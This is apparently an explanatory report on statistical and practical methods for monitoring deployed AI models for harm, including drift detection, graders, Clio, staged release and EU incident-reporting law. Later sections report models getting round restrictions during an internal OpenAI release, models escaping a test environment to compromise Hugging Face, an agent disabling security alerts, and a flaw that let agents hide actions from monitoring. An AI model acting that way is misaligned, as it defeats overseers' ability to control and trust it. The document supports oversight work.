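All of these methods need correct grades, which are slow and expensive to produce. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the grades with a second model that predicts where the deployed model will make large errors. Before release, the method uses labelled data to choose a cut-off so that most of the cases the second model flags are large errors. After release, it counts the flags and uses a confidence sequence to decide when there are too many.

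The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that false flags will not become more common after release. Nobody can check this without labels, for the same reason that nobody could work out the new hospital's error rate from temperature records alone in the fever example. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

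One test of the method used census data from American states and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each model was trained on one state's data from 2014 and then applied to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A more obvious approach, averaging the predicted errors, detected 1%. Missing about half of the harmful shifts is a serious weakness, but a developer with no labels would have detected almost none by averaging.

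Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources. A machine grades a large number of turns, people grade a small random sample, and the sample corrects the machine's errors:

estimated rate = machine's rate on the large set + (people's rate − machine's rate) on the sample

Suppose the automated grader flags 0.29% of a million turns. In a sample of 10,000 turns, it flags 29 and people find 21 failures. The estimate is 0.29% + (0.21% − 0.29%) = 0.21%. The formula based on the grader's sensitivity and specificity gives the same answer, but it relies on accuracy figures that may be out of date. With this method, people keep checking new turns, so the estimate stays right on average even if the grader gets worse.

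An estimate of the failure rate can combine human and machine grades, weighting the machine's grades by how closely they match the human ones. If the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and the true failure rate is 0.21%, the best weight makes each human grade provide as much information as about 2.4 human grades alone. But at a true rate of 0.01%, about eleven of every twelve machine flags are false. Each human grade then provides only as much information as about 1.08 alone, so even a million machine grades add almost nothing.

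*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. At each step the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 without. It raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The choice of grading model made a bigger difference. The average time to the alarm was 450 steps with the best of five grading models, GPT-4.1, and 509 with the weakest.

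These gains are modest, and in most experiments the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than 1%. Zhang and colleagues also show that machine grades can lengthen the delay. Adding and subtracting the grades widens the range of values the estimate can take, which a confidence sequence has to account for. The grades shorten the delay only if they reduce the noise enough to make up for this.

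### Alarms that respond to changed inputs

Monitoring an AI system's inputs takes much less work than measuring its failure rate. A developer can measure how much this month's prompts differ from last month's and raise an alarm when the difference grows. But the difference is a poor guide to harm. If requests for recipes, which an assistant handles almost perfectly, suddenly make up 30% of its traffic, the difference jumps while the failure rate falls.

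The distance can also miss a rise in failures, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. Suppose regulators halve the recommended dose of a common medicine, and the assistant keeps giving the old one. Users ask the same questions, so the distance doesn't change. A spreading jailbreak is nearly as hard to detect. If it grows from one prompt in a million to one in a thousand and always works, it adds about 10,000 failures a day but affects only 0.1% of the traffic, a change that ordinary variation between days would hide.

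Conformal test martingales are a more refined kind of drift alarm. They give each new item a strangeness score, such as the gap between the model's prediction and the truth. The item's p-value is the share of scores so far that are at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. If the data keep coming from the same source, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a gambler can bet against this. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple bet that multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so a very strange item with p = 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and an ordinary one with p = 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

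Ville's inequality again limits false alarms, but only those raised when nothing has changed, so a harmless change can still set off the monitor. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow drifts, one that hardly affected a classifier's accuracy and one that damaged it, and the martingales behaved much the same in both. When the data had already shifted before monitoring began, the martingales failed to detect the shift, because every item came from the same distribution. A monitor of this kind would not detect that an assistant had performed worse than in its tests from the first day, unless the monitoring started with test data collected before release.

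Prinster and colleagues start from such data and make the method less sensitive to harmless changes. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the main monitor starts reweighting the old data to match the new inputs, as importance weighting does. In a test on survey data about medical spending, the inputs shifted after the 500th item without making the predictions less reliable. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not.

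The two monitors also help to explain an alarm. If both react, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to help, whereas concept shift is more likely if only the main one does.

To measure speed, they introduced harmful concept shifts in three datasets and counted the items until the alarm. The comparison was with Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach of tracking the loss:

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Tracking the loss | Martingale, allowing for a late change | Loss, allowing for a late change |
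|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingales were three to five times faster in the first comparison, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared once both methods allowed for a change that began late. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory, which had left out an assumption about how new data may depend on the order of past data. They say the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

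The same difficulty arises when a developer watches the outputs. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, send a language model the same prompt many times, record how often each answer appears, and measure how far these shares move when conditions change. They stress that this distance doesn't show whether the change is desirable. If 10% of replies move from one good answer to another, the distance is the same as if they had moved to a dangerous one. To measure risk from the distribution, somebody has to decide how harmful each answer is.

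### When the monitor drifts

A grader can lose accuracy after release as easily as the model it monitors. Suppose the rate of invented drug interactions doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000 turns because users start having longer conversations, in which the grader catches only 45% of failures instead of 90%. The grader flags 9 real failures per 100,000 turns both before and after the change, so no statistical method applied to the flags could detect the rise. A small drop in specificity has the opposite effect: it adds false flags, so failures appear to rise even though the assistant hasn't changed.

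Google DeepMind ran into the problem of long inputs when it built monitors for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes need very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A common design averages a signal over the whole input, so a harmful passage of 100 words is easy to detect in a prompt of 1,000 words but hard to detect in one of 100,000.

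The researchers replaced the average with the strongest signal found anywhere in the input, or in any short stretch of it, which improved detection in long prompts. Training the probes on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. Their best arrangement sends a prompt to a full language model only when the probe is unsure, about 8% of the time, and made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. Google now uses probes of this kind in its products. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques only partly solve the problems of jailbreaks and conversations with several turns, and do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

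A monitor can also fail when neither the users nor the model has changed. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. They varied two settings that operators often adjust: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the numerical precision of its parameters, which operators lower to save memory.

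On one group of difficult questions, with eight small models, the answer sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst case 50.8%. The effect varied across models and datasets, and in some cases the mismatch did little harm or even made the sets too cautious, so an operator can't apply one standard correction. Calibrating separately for every setting in use and keeping the most cautious threshold restores the guarantee, but it produces larger and less informative sets.

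Changing the model itself raises a similar problem. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), existing sequential monitors of risk are valid only for one fixed model, although operators keep changing theirs. The paper proposes a single test for the whole deployment, in which each version has its own permitted error rate. The operator must fix the version, its permitted error rate and the test's next bet before the next question arrives, because choosing them after seeing the result would make the bet unfair and the test invalid.

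People can detect drift in an automated grader by regularly grading a random sample themselves, but for rare failures this check is as slow as the monitoring itself. To see that the grader now misses 55% of invented drug interactions instead of 10%, they need perhaps 20 real cases. At 20 failures per 100,000 turns, they would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen turns. Reading only the turns the grader flagged would not help, because the failures it misses are all among the turns it did not flag.

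## Gathering evidence of harm in practice: logs, reports and staged release

Monitoring covers only the conversations that a developer keeps and can grade. Much use leaves no such record, and the harm usually happens later, outside the conversation. Developers and researchers therefore also use traffic summaries, complaints, incident reports and studies of what happened to people afterwards.

### Sampling and grading conversations

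A random sample gives the right failure rate on average, but most of the grading effort goes into harmless replies. If a model invents drug interactions in 10 of every 100,000 turns, as in the earlier example, a sample of 100,000 turns will contain about ten of them, and the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 18 per 100,000. Suppose a filter that takes little compute selects the 1% of turns most likely to contain an invented interaction, and catches 90% of all invented interactions. If the developer grades 50,000 of the selected turns and 50,000 of the rest, the first group will contain about 450 invented interactions and the second probably none. The rate then lies between about 8 and 16 per 100,000, and almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from turns the filter did not select.

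*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a way to detect risk factors for psychological harm in an assistant's replies, and warns that a detection is not evidence of harm to any individual user. It suggests checking the detector on synthetic conversations and outside datasets to protect privacy, so that staff need not routinely read users' messages. But it cautions that the detector's probabilities may not carry over to live traffic. A developer who never reads real conversations therefore gives up the most direct way to find out whether the detector still works.

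When a safeguard blocks an action, the developer learns less about what the model would have done without it, as OpenAI notes in its account of how it measures alignment.

### Summaries of use

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
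2. Software groups conversations on similar topics.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
5. A model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Analysts don't have to list the problems in advance, so they can find kinds of misuse that no grader covers. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, and banned them. The pattern was not visible in any single conversation. Clio's results also showed where existing safety classifiers flagged too much or too little.

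On 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. That is accurate enough to describe common uses, but not rare ones. If the misclassified 6% were spread evenly over about 20 categories, each would gain about 0.3% of all conversations, and a category with a true share of 0.1% would look about four times as large as it is.

Clio can also leave out small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. A type of misuse that appeared in 40 of 100,000 sampled conversations would fall below it, even though an assistant with two million daily conversations would see 800 cases a day. A larger sample would help only if Clio put those conversations in a group of their own. It probably wouldn't do this for conversations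 with invented drug interactions, because it groups by topic and would put them with correct replies to the same questions. Analysts can colour the groups by a safety classifier's score, but then they depend on the classifier again.

Publishing more detail increases the risk to privacy. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that a leaked detail can identify someone, and that fear of this may stop people from asking for help with sensitive problems. It recommends cautious defaults, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that no one person's data noticeably changes them. The noise distorts small counts the most, including counts of rare harms.

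### Complaints, incidents and outcomes

User complaints can reveal problems that no grader is looking for, but people report only what they notice. Someone who believes an invented drug interaction or enjoys being flattered has no reason to complain. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. If a model invents 1,000 drug interactions a day and users report one in 200, the developer receives five reports. A rise to ten could mean that the failure rate has doubled, or that the developer has made the report button easier to find.

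Incident databases collect cases from many systems. Public ones rely largely on press coverage, so they over-represent dramatic events with an identifiable victim. They also don't record how many times the systems were used, so they can show that a kind of harm happens but not how often.

Some companies keep their own logs. OpenAI publishes selected cases from internal use, including one in which an agent turned off security alerts because it misread an instruction not to send workplace messages. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) describes a log for a bank-lobby assistant that answers in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The log stores each failure with its language and software version so that staff can retest it after a repair. In a trial of 81 replies, the average score was 23.15 out of 24, but scores differed between languages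 for 14 of the 27 questions, once by nine points. The trial is too small to show that the log reduces failures.

The best evidence of harm often comes from records kept for another purpose. The Michigan researchers could check Epic's sepsis model because the hospital's records showed which patients had sepsis. Waymo's crash rate is informative because it can be compared with records of human drivers' crashes. Similar records rarely exist for chat assistants. Hospitals don't usually record whether a patient consulted a chatbot, and removing names from conversations also prevents researchers from following up with users.

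Even with linked records, detecting small effects requires very large studies. Suppose one person in 1,000 goes to hospital each year because of a drug interaction, and the assistant raises that risk by 5% for its users. Among 100 million users, that would be 5,000 extra admissions a year. To detect the increase with 80% power, researchers would need about 6.4 million users and the same number of similar people who don't use the assistant.

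### Use that the developer cannot see

Clio's published results cover only individual users. They leave out business customers (including companies that build Claude into their own products) and customers whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. Suppose 30% of the assistant's turns come from customers like these, and it fails three times as often in those turns as in the rest. The developer would measure a failure rate of 0.29% when the true rate was 0.46%, and would underestimate failures by about 17,000 a day.

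Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even harder to observe. People can run them on their own computers, where the developer has no logs and can't impose an update. Hosting companies may keep records of the copies they run, but nobody sees all the use. Outsiders can test an open-weight model as much as they like, but they can't learn from those tests what people ask it. Some users also retrain their copies, which changes the failure rate.

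Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of systems that can generate intimate images of people without their consent should correct misuse that they observe, but only through measures that are reasonable given how they released the system. The regulation gives open-source release as an example.

### Staged release as an experiment

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a few users and widens access only if the results are good. To measure harm reliably, the release needs four things:

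- limited access for a randomly chosen group, so that the first users resemble the later ones
- a comparison group that keeps the old version over the same days
- a stopping rule, written in advance, that names the failures to count and the increase that ends the trial
- a decision after each stage either to roll back to the old version or to expand

The comparison group guards against outside changes such as a flu season, which would lead both groups to ask more medical questions, so a difference between the groups would still point to the new version. Suppose each group sends 100,000 turns a day, and the new version doubles the rate of invented drug interactions from 10 to 20 per 100,000. If the versions were equally good, each failure would be equally likely to come from either group, so the developer can apply the betting method to the failures alone. The developer would stop the trial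 after about 80 failures, in just under three days, with at most a 1% chance of ever stopping a version that was no worse. This takes longer than it would if the developer knew the old rate exactly.

Stages also limit how much harm the developer risks in order to learn something. After the original test, releasing the assistant to everyone at once would have risked up to 3,000 cases of fatal advice on the first day. If the developer grades every turn correctly and each stage produces no fatal advice, the rule of three gives these limits:

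| Stage | Turns | Most cases that earlier evidence allows in this stage | Upper bound per day at full release, after a clean stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users for 3 days | 300,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 10% of users for 7 days | 7 million | 70 | 4 |
| 50% of users for 7 days | 35 million | 15 | 0.9 |

The whole trial takes 17 days, so it can't show harms that build up over a year. Attackers may also pay little attention to a version that few people have. The trial protects users only if it measures the right thing. OpenAI had a comparison group for the GPT-4o update but measured what users liked. Rolling back a release stops new failures but doesn't undo old ones, such as wrong entries that an agent has already made in a firm's records.

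### The pause of July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release, inside the company, of a model that could work alone for very long periods. While staff used it under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. In some cases each step looked acceptable on its own, and only the whole sequence showed that the model was working towards something its users would not have approved.

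OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, which earlier training had not taught it to do well enough. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of single actions, and can pause the work and alert the user. Users can also inspect sessions more easily.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

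The case is good evidence for limited release, since a small monitored group exposed failures that the tests had missed. Containment was incomplete, because at least one unapproved action reached a public website. The evidence for the new safeguards is weaker, because OpenAI tested them on the kinds of incident that had guided their design and had no comparison group. It also didn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't judge how much the weeks without reported incidents show.

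### Harm before any public release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that tests before public release come too late for some dangers. It contrasted AI with products such as cars and toys, where the main risk falls on the customer. A powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue unintended goals while being trained or used internally.

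METR still considers testing before release necessary. It also wants companies to forecast what their models will be able to do and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Its other recommendations are stronger security, monitoring of internal use, public disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. The sum in the formula for H should therefore start on the first day of internal use. The formula doesn't cover theft, because the developer's own copy may never produce a harmful reply.

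In July 2026, an internal OpenAI test of its models' cybersecurity skills harmed an outside company. The models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

Companies have let outsiders see more of their internal work. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

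From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the system as of 21 July or earlier, and it's unclear whether this included the new whole-session monitor. OpenAI said that it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. If a flaw this large went undetected, weeks without recorded incidents would be much less reassuring.

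In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors, outside organisations that work within the company for a time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
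| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests |

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

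Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher said that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

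The assessors may find out whether a company's monitors work and whether its tests have gaps, which would help outsiders judge the company's claims. Their tasks concern training and internal use, so they won't measure how often the released product harms people.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them after release under a written plan. These systems include AI for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary chat assistant doesn't automatically count as high-risk. A 2026 regulation requires the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Spain's AI supervisor has already issued a guide advising providers to track indicators of how the system is working, keep logs, set automatic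 alerts and test accuracy regularly, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

Providers must also report serious incidents. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a guide to the rules in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, says these include deaths, serious injuries to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Harm counts even if the system caused it indirectly, for example through a recommendation that a person followed. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days in especially urgent cases such as a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it and tell the provider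 about risks and incidents.

The 2026 regulation postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

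The start date for monitoring and incident reports is less clear, because these duties are in a different chapter of the Act from the rules that the EU postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that they have applied to some AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it's doubtful that a regulator could enforce the duties before those rules take effect.

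Other rules already cover the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents with these models in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch warn that the law may not require companies to report future incidents.

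A provider can report only the incidents it learns about, and the reply that led to an injury may look ordinary in the logs. Some harms also have no single moment to report. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticize the European Commission's draft guidance for assuming that an incident involves one system and one event. They cite pricing algorithms at German fuel stations, which raised prices without any agreement to do so. The same assumption would exclude the case of a user who slowly grew dependent on an assistant.
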